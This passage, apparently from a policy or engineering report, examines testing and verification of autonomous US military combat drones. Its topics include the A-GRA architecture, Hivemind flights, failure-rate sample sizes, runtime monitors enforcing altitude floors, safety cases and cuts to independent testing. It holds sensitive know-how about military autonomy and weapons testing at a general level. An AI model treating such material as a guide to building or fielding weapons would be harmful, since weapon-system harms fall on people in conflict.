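The government's web page for the standard, Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, overstates the flight testing. It says that Sidekick and Hivemind have both flown General Atomics' and Anduril's prototypes, and cites Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. In that article, however, Ben Bradley of Shield AI explains that the Air Force had paired Hivemind with Anduril's aircraft for flight tests. Hivemind flew General Atomics' prototype, the YFQ-42A, only in simulation, although it had flown the older General Atomics drone on which the YFQ-42A is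 based.

Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ, a test aircraft related to the YFQ-48A, provides a better example. According to Open Arsenal's summary, Hivemind flew a combat air patrol and manoeuvred to engage a target during one flight, then handed control back to Northrop's own software, Prism. Hivemind has therefore flown on jets from at least two competing manufacturers that use government reference architectures.

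Estimates of how long a change takes vary widely. Dayton said in 2025 that replacing one human-machine interface with another had once taken four months but took less than five hours in the laboratory. Open Arsenal claims more broadly that mission software can move between platforms "in hours rather than months". Bradley said that putting Hivemind on a new aircraft takes weeks. Anduril described working with Shield AI for several months to prepare for the February flight, including many simulations and tests with the actual hardware.

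These figures probably measure different jobs. Connecting two sides that already comply with the standard may take only hours, but checking that the combination behaves properly takes much longer. The February flight was also the first of its kind, so later integrations should be faster. An independent evaluator could record the total working hours from receiving new software to clearing it for flight, and compare them with the hours for a similar project that did not use A-GRA.

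Some of Hivemind's portability may also come from Shield AI's design. The software has flown on several other drones and a helicopter, so it is an unusually favourable test case. A small company's first product, written only from the published documents, would be a better test of whether A-GRA makes software portable in general.

### Navy trials and allied pilots

The US Navy has tried Hivemind on the BQM-177A, a jet normally used as a target. Shield AI (2026) reports that a first flight in August 2025 checked the aircraft's control laws and some basic behaviours, and that Hivemind flew two of the jets together over a California test range that December. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, describes the December flight as its first of a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the remote operator's visual range. The work took 16 months.

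The trial is good evidence that software developed for one service can be useful to another, but weaker evidence for A-GRA, since engineers may have adapted Hivemind to the target drone in other ways. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Tests CCA Operations With MQ-20* reports that the Navy has also used General Atomics' MQ-20 to test mission planning for its own future drones.

Allies are interested in sharing the drones themselves. Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, developed in Australia, flew with American and coalition aircraft in a Pacific exercise in June 2026. American and Australian fighter pilots will be technically able to take turns controlling the same MQ-28, according to a Boeing official in Aviation Week's *Common Standard Opens Up CCA Sharing Between Australia, U.S.*

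Unlike the February swap, which changed the software that carries out the orders, this changes the person giving them and can leave the software the same. That would be useful if, for example, an Australian fighter had to go home to refuel while the drone could stay.

The two air forces would still need to agree on rules for handovers as well as message formats. They may have different rules about what a drone may attack, so at a handover the drone would need to receive the new pilot's limits as well as commands. They would also have to decide who is responsible if the drone acts on the previous pilot's order after the handover.

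UK Defence Journal reports that the Netherlands is working with the United States on open architectures for semi-autonomous aircraft, and that Dutch personnel watched the YFQ-44A at Creech. So far, this is better evidence of allied interest than of a standard that several countries use.

### Are the drones more proficient or more trusted?

The published flight results are mostly lists of completed tasks. An official said in February that both Sidekick and Hivemind had "performed as expected". Jensen compared them to student pilots, who first have to show they can stay in their assigned airspace and avoid other aircraft. He wants them to eventually match a highly proficient fighter pilot. The formation flights suggest progress since then, but the Air Force has not released scores that would show how much, or whether A-GRA contributed.

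A-GRA could make proficiency easier to measure, however. Comparisons between autonomous systems are often unfair because the aircraft and sensors differ as well as the software. On 24 February, two software packages did the same tests on the same aircraft in one flight. If the Air Force repeated the flight many times, varied which package went first, and gave both unexpected problems, it could learn a lot about which one makes better decisions. It has reported only that both completed the tests.

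The 2025 slides list a "common user experience" among the standard's aims. This may help with trust, since pilots who use the same controls for every drone should have less to learn and make fewer mistakes.

But similar controls can make differences in behaviour hard to notice. Suppose a pilot has learned over twenty sorties that a drone turns away early when an enemy radar detects it. A new software package, or even just an update, then makes the drone continue for another 20 kilometres. The aircraft and the display look the same, so the pilot has no obvious reason to change their expectations and may send the drone somewhere they would have avoided had they known about the change.

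This can happen more often when the software is easier to replace. Officers in the programme seem aware of the problem. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force's Warfare Center, expects experience with the drones to show how software changes affect pilots and their training. Jensen also wants to ask a language model why a drone acted as it did, though the answer would be useful only if it gave the real reason. The evidence on trust will consist mainly of plans until the Air Force publishes how often pilots accept good decisions and correct bad ones.

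### Does separating the software make it safer?

The safety argument for A-GRA is that engineers can update the mission software often because the flight software, which keeps the aircraft in the air, stays the same. If an update requests a turn that is too hard, the flight software should limit it. The 2025 slides claim this "minimizes" the effect of new capabilities on airworthiness. By July 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* went further, promising rapid updates "without impacting airworthiness".

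The argument depends on reliable flight software, but on 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. The aircraft was destroyed, and nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot error involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software and resumed flights on 21 May.

In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), the company's president said the autopilot on its slower drones has flown about 9.3 million hours, but the YFQ-42A needed a new one that could handle hard turns without overstressing the aircraft. The new autopilot had made only about 43 flights.

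The published cause of the crash has nothing to do with mission autonomy, so the crash is not evidence against separating the two kinds of software. But it shows that the software meant to provide protection can be new and unproven. A mission update could also expose a hidden fault in that software. For example, new tactics might call for a combination of speed and turn that is within the official limits but has never been flown by the autopilot.

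Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. Losing an uncrewed prototype in the desert is better than discovering the fault in combat, but finding one fault does not show that testing will find most of the others before the drones enter service.

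Airworthiness is also only part of safety. A mission software update might make the drone misidentify a friendly aircraft or leave a crewed fighter unprotected, even if the flight software carries out every manoeuvre correctly. A shared architecture cannot ensure that the software its users build is safe in these ways. The UK government's *PYRAMID Exploiter's Pack Version 4.1* (2023), part of Britain's comparable standard for aircraft mission systems, makes users responsible for ensuring that whatever they build with it meets their safety needs. Testers will therefore have to judge each new version of the mission software, and A-GRA is designed to let companies produce new versions more often.

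## Why are these properties hard to verify?

To judge a new version of mission software, testers need to know what it should do and try it in conditions like those in which it will be used. Both are harder with an autonomous system, so Zacharias and colleagues recommended only more research on testing. In a footnote, they call these systems "moving targets" because their surroundings, behaviour, and internal hardware and software may all change. A four-page appendix outlines the problems and some possible directions.

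Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification meets the need. Both depend on working out in advance what the system should do, but the 2019 volume recommends systems that can handle situations nobody foresaw. It acknowledges that nobody knew how to test these systems. A designer who followed all of its recommendations would probably build something harder to test, and the volume offers no way to weigh the benefit of a property against that difficulty.

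### Why testing carries so much of the burden

The appendix first describes how engineers show that an ordinary aircraft is safe. They list the hazards, work out which combinations of faults could cause them, and improve the design until each hazard is unlikely enough. Tests alone cannot establish very low probabilities, so engineers also rely on arguments about features of the design, such as redundancy. If each of two independent pumps fails on one flight in 1,000, both fail on about one flight in a million.

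Extra copies of a program don't protect against a mistake in its logic, because every copy fails in the same conditions. If one copy fails on one flight in 1,000, a second copy will fail on that same flight. Engineers therefore can't use redundancy to argue that the software is reliable, and again have to rely on testing.

The appendix draws on the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015), written by a working group from several services and agencies. The group named four challenges in verifying autonomous systems: they have too many possible states to test, they work in unpredictable environments, their parts interact in unintended ways, and they have to communicate with people and hand over control safely. The group also noted that certification often assumed a human operator would make up for the software's weaknesses, which an operator who has lost contact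 with a drone cannot do.

The group set five goals for research:

- write requirements that engineers can analyse mathematically
- produce evidence of correct behaviour at every stage of design
- record test results so that later testers can reuse them
- monitor systems in use and recover from dangerous behaviour
- combine the evidence into a structured argument that the system is safe, with parts that other programmes can reuse.

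The 2019 appendix calls for much the same research. The Pentagon's testing office held workshops on the subject in 2015, 2019 and 2022, according to the Department of War's *Autonomous Systems* web page. Yet the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) still lists most of the problems the working group identified ten years earlier.

Verification doesn't have to be perfect, though. Engineers run existing software through a series of checks to become more confident in it, and the working group called it a "misguided assumption" that anyone tests it exhaustively. Autonomous systems need checks that build confidence in the same way.

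### What each property does to testing

A system with situated agency has to handle the weather, terrain, bystanders and enemies that a human operator used to handle, so it faces a huge range of conditions. The Department of Defense estimates that a system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations. Forty conditions that can each be present or absent produce 1.1 trillion combinations, and a simulator running 1,000 a second would need about 35 years to test them all.

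Testers need far fewer tests if most faults depend on only one or two conditions, because the 40 conditions give only 3,120 possible pairs of settings and a single test covers 780 of them. But the system also acts on its surroundings, and an enemy reacts to what it does, so testers have to consider sequences of events as well as starting conditions.

Adaptive cognition multiplies those sequences. Lockheed's dogfighting program chose among three fighting styles ten times a second, so it had 59,049 possible sequences of choices in one second of flight. Most would never occur, but it is hard to predict which ones will. Separate methods do help testers, who can examine each one alone and may be able to prove that a hand-written one is correct. But they still have to test the selector, especially in situations where the methods would do different things.

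Experiential learning can make earlier evidence out of date. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches, learns to avoid brown surfaces, and might then refuse to cross safe brown ground. A system that keeps learning from routine missions may also forget how to handle a rare emergency.

Developers can keep test results valid by freezing the software before the final tests, but a system that never changes is easier for an enemy to predict. A compromise is to collect data in service, retrain the software at base and test the new version before release. Each set of test results then applies to a known version.

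Multiagent emergence limits what testers can learn from a single machine. Suppose several drones are watching a border, and each moves to fill any gap that a neighbour leaves. One drone does this correctly in every test. In the field, a decoy draws away the drone at one end, its neighbour moves to fill the gap, the next drone follows, and soon the far end of the border is unguarded, even though every drone has followed its rule. Testers would have to try the whole group to find this problem, and a test with four drones might not predict what eight would do.

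Zacharias and colleagues warn that some surprises of this kind may have no single root cause. They suggest extending the safety argument as people discover new surprises. This is realistic, but it means people will discover some of them while the system is in service.

Task flexibility makes correct behavior harder to define. According to the Department of Defense, engineers designed the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, and aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. A drone that discovered a new tactic in a similar way would show the flexibility that the 2019 volume recommends, but its earlier tests would provide little evidence about whether the tactic was safe.

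Peer flexibility also makes it harder to verify who is responsible for what. If a drone can change roles, testers have to check that someone is doing every critical job under each arrangement and during each change. For example, a drone might hand the job of watching for missiles to a pilot who hasn't noticed the request. Zacharias and colleagues think these checks will require models of what people can do, as well as models of the machine.

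Trust cannot be tested without people. The Department of Defense says that questionnaires are not enough to evaluate a team, and that existing measures do not capture how well people and machines work as partners. Crews need to work with the system in realistic missions, including some in which it gives bad advice. Since people's reliance changes with experience, a trial with new users may not predict how much they will rely on the system after a year.

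Transparency is the one recommended property that mainly makes testing easier. Suppose a drone stops following a truck. Testers cannot tell from its behaviour alone whether the camera lost the truck, the software misidentified it, or the planner calculated that fuel was low. A record of what the drone sensed, concluded and considered could show them which part to fix.

An internal recording can also reveal that a system was right for the wrong reason, but only if it captures the real cause of the system's behaviour. In another of the department's examples, a car appears to recognise stop signs but is stopping for a certain shade of red. A log that recorded only "stop sign detected" would not reveal the fault. The department accepts that internal recordings may not be enough to make an AI component understandable.

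### How many missions are enough?

Suppose a drone must fail on fewer than one mission in 1,000. If its true failure rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of completing *n* missions without a failure would be 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. For 95% confidence, testers need enough missions that such a lucky run would happen no more than 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

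| Failure rate to rule out | Missions needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

Four drones each flying one mission a day would take just over two years to complete 2,995 missions. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4,700 missions, and two would raise it to about 6,300. The YFQ-42A's new autopilot had made about 43 flights. Even if it had completed all of them without a failure, that would have shown with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one flight in 15 would fail.

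The acceptable failure rate depends on the kind of failure. The Air Force might accept losing a cheap drone on one mission in 100, and checking that rate takes about 300 missions. It would want attacks on friendly aircraft to be far rarer, and flight tests alone could hardly demonstrate a rate that low.

The calculation also assumes that the missions are independent and representative. Flying the same route 3,000 times in good weather would mostly show that the drone can fly that route in good weather. Even a varied set of missions can mislead. If an enemy jammed the drone's signals in one test mission out of 100, a campaign of 3,000 missions would include about 30 with jamming, and 30 successes cannot rule out a failure rate of 9% under jamming. In a war where the enemy jammed every mission, a drone that had passed its tests might fail on nearly one mission in ten.

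Trials with people are usually much smaller. If 20 pilots each received five bad recommendations and rejected all 100, the same formula would suggest that pilots miss fewer than 3% of bad recommendations. But one pilot's five decisions are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the formula would suggest.

A software change can mean that the whole system has to be verified again. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) points out that changing any part of a system invalidates an analysis that treated it as a single unit. In practice, old results still have some value after a small change, but it is hard to say what counts as small in a learned system, as Lockheed's engineers found when they changed graphics processors.

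If a supplier updated its software every month and testers started over each time, they would need to run about 100 missions a day. A simulator can easily do that, but the resulting guarantee applies to the simulated system. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to later work.

### Does a common architecture make testing easier?

Zacharias and colleagues argue that dividing a system into layers simplifies testing, because each layer is smaller than the whole. The Department of Defense also expects a common architecture to let testers reuse recording equipment and analysis tools, and compare competing products more directly. But the department warns that the architecture can hide dependencies between modules, and that parts that work well separately may fail together.

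The number of test missions matters most when parts are interchangeable. In the earlier example of five vehicles and four software packages, testing all 20 pairings at 3,000 missions each would take 60,000 missions.

Testing the vehicles and packages separately doesn't cut the work by more than half, as it might seem to, because the failure rates of the two parts add up. For a pair to fail on fewer than one mission in 1,000, the vehicle and the software could each be allowed to fail on one in 2,000. Combining the results also lowers confidence. Under the rule Vin and colleagues use to combine independent evidence, 97.5% confidence in each part gives about 95% in the pair. Each part therefore needs about 7,400 tests without a failure.

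| What the military wants to test | Tests of whole pairings | Tests of separate parts |
|---|---|---|
| All five vehicles with all four packages | 60,000 | 66,000 |
| A changed package on all five vehicles | 15,000 | 7,400 |
| A sixth vehicle with all four packages | 12,000 | 7,400 |

Separate testing takes slightly more tests at first, although many of them should be cheaper than full missions. It has the advantage once something changes, and a common architecture is supposed to make changes easier. But the figures in the last column are useful only if results for separate parts also apply to the combination. A vehicle that passed 7,400 tests with gentle turns might still fail when a new package requires hard turns.

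### Reasoning from parts to the whole

Computer scientists have a method for this called assume-guarantee reasoning. Engineers write down what each part assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. They then check that the guarantees of some parts satisfy the assumptions of others. In this invented example, a drone has to stay at least 100 metres from the fighter it accompanies:

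| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter's data link | The link is working | The fighter's reported position is within 20 metres of its true one |
| Drone's navigation | Satellite signals are available | The drone's reported position is within 30 metres of its true one |
| Mission autonomy | It receives both positions | The planned path stays 200 metres from the fighter's reported position, with no turn harder than 5 g |
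| Flight software | No requested turn is harder than 5 g | The drone stays within 50 metres of the planned path, as its navigation measures it |

In the worst case, all the errors bring the aircraft closer together, and the distance is 200 − 20 − 30 − 50 = 100 metres. The mission autonomy's limit on turns satisfies the flight software's assumption. The guarantee for the whole system still depends on a working data link and satellite signals. If another company supplies new mission autonomy, it only has to show that its product meets the same guarantees, and nobody has to test the navigation again.

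Engineers can automate much of this checking. *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016), a set of slides from the avionics company Rockwell Collins, describes AGREE, a program that automatically checks software designs.

Learned parts are harder to include because engineers can rarely prove what they will do. Vin and colleagues work around this in a simplified emergency braking system for a car. The system measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a learned camera system, and uses the middle of the three readings. The radar is accurate if that car is wide enough, and the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. When both are accurate, the middle reading must be accurate too, however badly the camera performs. The researchers could therefore prove that the distance was accurate in those conditions and concentrate their tests on other conditions.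 For the same amount of computing, this gave a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system.

Proofs used to take a lot of work, but AI is making them easier to produce. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the braking proofs by hand. For a drone example of similar complexity, Claude Code produced the proofs in a few minutes, and a separate program checked them. But producing a proof faster does not make its assumptions true. The braking proofs assume that the speedometer is accurate and that the sensors meet their makers' specifications.

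### Where the reasoning can fail

Two parts may exchange data in the right format but interpret it differently. A drone's new navigation module might report height above the ground where the old one reported height above sea level. Both numbers are in metres, so a simple check would accept them, and the drone could fly into a hill. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore holds that engineers have to verify the interfaces as well as the parts. It still favours working from parts to the whole, because an accurate model of a complete learned system is generally too complex to verify.

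Parts can also affect each other without using an interface. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) gives the example of Concorde's tyres. Their normal connections with the aircraft were mechanical and thermal, but a disintegrating tyre could pierce the fuel tanks in the wings. Nobody would find that danger by studying only the tyre and its normal connections. Rushby's *Compositional Assurance* adds that software modules can interact through the vehicle they control or through resources they share. For example, a faulty target recognition program in a drone might use so much computing time that the navigation program reports the drone's position late.

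Engineers can prevent many software interactions of this kind by partitioning, in which the underlying computer system stops one program from interfering with another's memory, processing time or communications. Partitioning cannot stop a program from sending wrong data, so engineers also have to make assumptions, for each part, about how the others behave when they fail. In Rushby's example, an engine controller supplies data to the thrust reverser, which helps an aircraft slow down after landing. The reverser has to do something safe if the data stops or becomes corrupt. Engineers also have to show that a failure in one part will not set off progressively worse failures through the system.

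Circular arguments are another danger. The engine controller may work correctly if the reverser does, and vice versa, but both statements would still be true if neither worked. Rushby notes sound ways to handle such cases. One is to show that both parts start correctly, and that if both have worked up to a given moment, each will work at the next.

Aviation faced many of these problems when manufacturers began running several aircraft functions on shared computers. This promised cheaper and more flexible systems, but Kelly warned of "significant problems in certification" in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (2001). The usual safety argument covered one complete system with a fixed design, but the new systems were meant to be rearranged. Several years later, Rushby still knew of no strict certification regime that endorsed reasoning from parts to the whole,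 as he wrote in *Compositional Certification*. The US aviation regulator certified only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, although it had limited procedures for reusing software.

Assume-guarantee reasoning requires guarantees that engineers can state exactly, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft. Conventional avionics mostly allowed this, but nobody can yet write an equally exact guarantee that an autonomous drone will choose good tactics, or that its pilot will notice when it chooses bad ones. The drone in the example could stay 100 metres from the fighter throughout a battle and never be in the right place to defend it.

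## How do military testers verify autonomous systems today?

American testers cannot guarantee that an autonomous system will use good tactics, so they combine several methods that each cover part of the problem. The methods work best for limits that engineers can state in numbers, such as a minimum altitude. Current rules also require testers to check whether operators can predict and interpret a system's behavior, but they set no pass mark.

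### The directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It applies to weapons, and defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase the directive does not define. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that American diplomats said in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances.

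The directive requires a weapon to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. After a software change, testers must check that the safety features still work, and if learning gives the weapon a new way of operating, they must test that too. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's displays. Senior officials also review some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

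Outsiders cannot tell how strict these reviews are because the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through them, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress has at least added a requirement to report waivers, and AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces the text.

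A weapon's category can also depend on how people use it. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, although its operator makes the final decision to strike. If a commander stopped requiring the operator's approval, the drone would move into a more autonomous category without any change to its code. Tests done with an operator approving each strike would then be little evidence of how the drone behaves without that approval.

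The directive is due for revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI. The memorandum calls for both faster adoption and "rigorous" testing. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary that he was concerned a quick revision might leave less time for testing. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no revised directive appears to have been made public by early December.

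Planning software such as the tools in the DASH experiments mostly falls outside the directive, because it recommends attacks without carrying them out. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the next defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

### What the test manual covers

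Developmental tests check whether a system meets its specification, while operational tests check whether ordinary military users can do their jobs with it in realistic conditions. In 2025, the Department of Defense published two guidebooks for developmental testing, one on autonomous systems and the other titled *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*. The AI guidebook covers topics including synthetic data and how far testers can see inside a model. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, explain that the department's instructions and manuals state its requirements, while guidebooks add detail.

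*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the Department of Defense's binding rules for operational testing. Developers may see some of the data used to test a learned model, but testers must also keep an independent set that the developers never see. That set must include unfamiliar conditions and may include misleading inputs. Without it, developers could tune a model to do well on the known examples even though it couldn't handle new ones.

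Testing on hidden examples works better for a program that recognises vehicles in photographs than for one that flies a drone, because each turn the drone makes changes the situation it faces next. To judge the drone's tactics, testers need a simulator or a real exercise that responds to what it does.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until methods for testing them mature. It therefore does not yet cover some of the most capable software, such as the learned dogfighting programs and planning tools built on language models. These systems still have to meet the Pentagon's general testing rules.

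Its guidance on human-systems integration is broader. Testers must examine workload, how easy the interface is to use, and the instructions users receive. They must also assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected operating envelope, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Each programme needs a strategy for evaluating the people and the machine as a team.

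Operational testing also has to keep pace with software updates and continue after a system enters service, which means more work for testers on each programme. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) similarly want testing to be a process that starts early in development instead of a single event.

### Fewer independent testers

The armed services run most operational tests themselves. Much of the independent scrutiny comes from the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which reviews the services' plans and results and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. Because DOT&E doesn't buy weapons, it has less reason to overlook a bad result.

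In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian workforce to 30 and end its contractor support within a week. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, between 100 and 200 contract staff stood to lose their work. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. He estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year.

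Sources differ on the office's earlier size. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. The posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 in May 2025. They fell to 30 the following month and rose to 45 by January 2026. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) puts the budget cut at almost 80%.

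DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, a drop that GAO attributes to several factors. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. DOT&E staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

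The reorganisation streamlined some processes, but GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. This is a particular problem for autonomous systems, because a reviewer who doesn't understand how a system learned may not notice which test is missing.

### Checking a simulator against flight

A simulator can run far more missions than an aircraft can fly, but testers need to know where they can believe it. Suppose they want to predict how much height a drone loses when it pulls out of a dive:

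1. They state what they will use the simulator for, and over what range of speeds, weights and dive angles.
2. They record its predictions before anyone flies.
3. They fly a sample of dives across that range and compare the results with the predictions.
4. Engineers correct the simulator, and testers check it against new flights that played no part in the correction.
5. An official accredits it for that use and that range.

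In a hypothetical example, the simulator predicts that an aircraft will lose 80 metres of altitude in one type of dive, but in five flights it loses 82, 88, 85, 91 and 84 metres. Engineers adjust the simulator to match the average of 86. The aircraft then loses 97 metres on a flight with full fuel tanks. Only this new flight shows that the adjustment made the simulator fit the first five flights without correcting how it handled weight. The autopilot error behind the YFQ-42A crash also involved weight.

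Testers can check a simulated aircraft against a real one, but they have no comparable way to check a simulated enemy, because real opponents hide their tactics and change them during a war. So a simulator that reliably predicts whether a drone will survive a hard turn may still be poor evidence that the turn was a good tactical choice.

Testers can fill part of the gap by combining real aircraft with people in simulators and computer-generated forces, an approach the manual encourages. GAO also wants Pentagon policy to require iterative testing with digital twins, simulations that engineers keep up to date with data from the real system. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations on testing, partly agreed with five, and rejected one.

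### A monitor that enforces a minimum altitude

Runtime assurance limits the harm a complex controller can do, even if nobody fully understands the controller. A simpler, trusted monitor tracks the controller and takes over when the controller is about to break a safety limit. Auto-GCAS works this way with a human pilot in place of the controller.

In this invented example, a learned controller flies a drone that must stay at least 300 metres above flat ground. Ten times a second, the monitor does the following:

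1. It reads the drone's height, speed and dive angle.
2. It calculates the lowest height at which a recovery could still clear the 300-metre floor.
3. If the drone is above that height, the monitor lets the controller continue.
4. If not, it blocks the controller's commands, and a simple backup program levels the wings and pulls up.
5. It returns control once the drone is climbing and has 100 metres to spare, so that control does not flick back and forth.

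The monitor calculates the takeover height like this:

takeover height = floor + *vt* sin *d* + *r*(1 − cos *d*) + margin

Here *v* is the speed, *d* is the dive angle, *t* is the delay before the drone starts to pull up, and *r* is the radius of the curve it follows while pulling up. Suppose the speed is 200 metres per second, the delay is half a second, and the drone can pull up with an acceleration of 30 metres per second squared. The radius is then 200² ÷ 30, or 1,333 metres. A margin of 20 metres allows for errors in the altimeter and the simulator.

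| Dive angle | Height lost during the delay | Height lost in the pull-up | Takeover height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0 m | 0 m | 320 m |
| 10° | 17 m | 20 m | 358 m |
| 20° | 34 m | 80 m | 435 m |
| 40° | 64 m | 312 m | 696 m |

A monitor like this can greatly reduce the amount of testing. Suppose the drone must drop below the floor on fewer than one mission in 50,000. Showing this directly would take about 150,000 missions without a failure, by the earlier sample-size calculation. But if the controller needs rescuing on fewer than one mission in 50, and the monitor fails in fewer than one rescue in 1,000, the combined rate is low enough. Testers could show both with about 180 ordinary missions and 3,700 deliberately triggered rescues. At the Auto-GCAS tests' average of about 16 recoveries per flight, the rescues would take roughly 230 flights.

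The saving depends on the controller and the monitor failing independently. If a faulty altimeter makes the controller dive and also gives the monitor a safe height reading, both will fail together. The monitor therefore needs its own source of height data, and testers have to include bad sensor readings in their trials.

Monitors can also conflict with each other. One that pulls the drone up to avoid the ground might send it towards a fighter above, so designers have to decide which limit takes priority.

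### Proving the monitor correct

The monitor is small enough for engineers to try to prove that it works for every possible input, which no number of test flights could show. They describe the requirement, the program and the aircraft mathematically, and use software to check the proof.

The proof could work from one check to the next. It would show that if the drone is high enough to recover at one check, either it will still be high enough at the next check or the monitor will start a recovery that keeps it above the floor. If this holds for every check, a drone that starts high enough will never drop below the floor.

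Trying to prove it reveals a mistake in the formula, which assumes that the dive angle stays the same during the half-second delay. Suppose the drone is in a 20° dive at 435 metres when the monitor triggers a pull-up, and the dive steepens to 25° before the pull-up begins. The drone loses about 38 metres during the delay and 125 in the pull-up, so it bottoms out at roughly 272 metres, even with a perfect altimeter. Engineers can correct the formula by using the steepest angle the drone could reach before the pull-up begins. Ordinary tests might have missed the problem if the controller rarely steepened a dive during the delay.

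Engineers can sometimes prove properties of learned components too. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did so for neural networks from a prototype collision avoidance system for drones. Each network had only 300 artificial neurons, and proofs about much larger networks are far harder.

### Linking claims to evidence

Testers now have a proof, a simulator and some flight results, but none of these shows by itself that the drone will stay above 300 metres. An assurance case connects them by dividing a main claim into smaller ones and linking each of these to evidence. A useful case also states what would make the evidence wrong.

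| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor always acts early enough | Formal proof | The drone can steepen its dive faster than the proof assumes |
| The pull-up loses no more height than predicted | Simulator checked against flights | The drone carries a heavier load than in the tests |
| The measured height is accurate enough | Laboratory tests and flights | An enemy jams the sensor |
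| The monitor always runs on time | Tests of the flight computer | New mission software takes too much computing time |

If a supplier changes the mission software, engineers can check which claims depend on it. They would have to repeat the tests of computing time but might be able to keep the altimeter results.

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a claims-based process of this kind for American military AI, which they hope will let the Pentagon field useful systems quickly without missing critical risks. The operational test manual similarly directs testers to collect evidence and develop a "rationale" for performance across the full range of operating conditions, but it doesn't require them to set out every step of the argument.

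British practice is more demanding than American practice. The Ministry of Defence's safety standard, Defence Standard 00-56, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. American safety engineers more often list the hazards, rate how likely and severe each one is, and ask an official to accept the remaining risk. For autonomous systems, the British method has the advantage that people must state the environment, so a safety case for patrols over the sea would plainly not cover a city.

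Safety cases can also be badly flawed. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed serious fire hazards. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long, and they collected documents to support that belief instead of looking for reasons to doubt it.

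Allied policies on human involvement also vary. The Cove, an Australian Army website, contrasts the American wording about "appropriate" human judgment with other countries' wording. Britain's phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", is about as vague. The more important difference is that the British rules require a written argument that the system is safe. Someone competent still has to check that argument, so copying the British approach would not make up for the loss of expert reviewers at DOT&E.

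### The X-62A flights

In a staged release, a system has to succeed at a limited task before testers give it a broader one. A drone might start over an empty range with simulated opponents, then fly far from crewed aircraft, and only later fly close to them. Testers should decide in advance what the system must achieve at each stage and which results would return it to an earlier one. They should also decide how many stages each new software version must repeat. Otherwise, a supplier could keep permissions granted to an earlier version.

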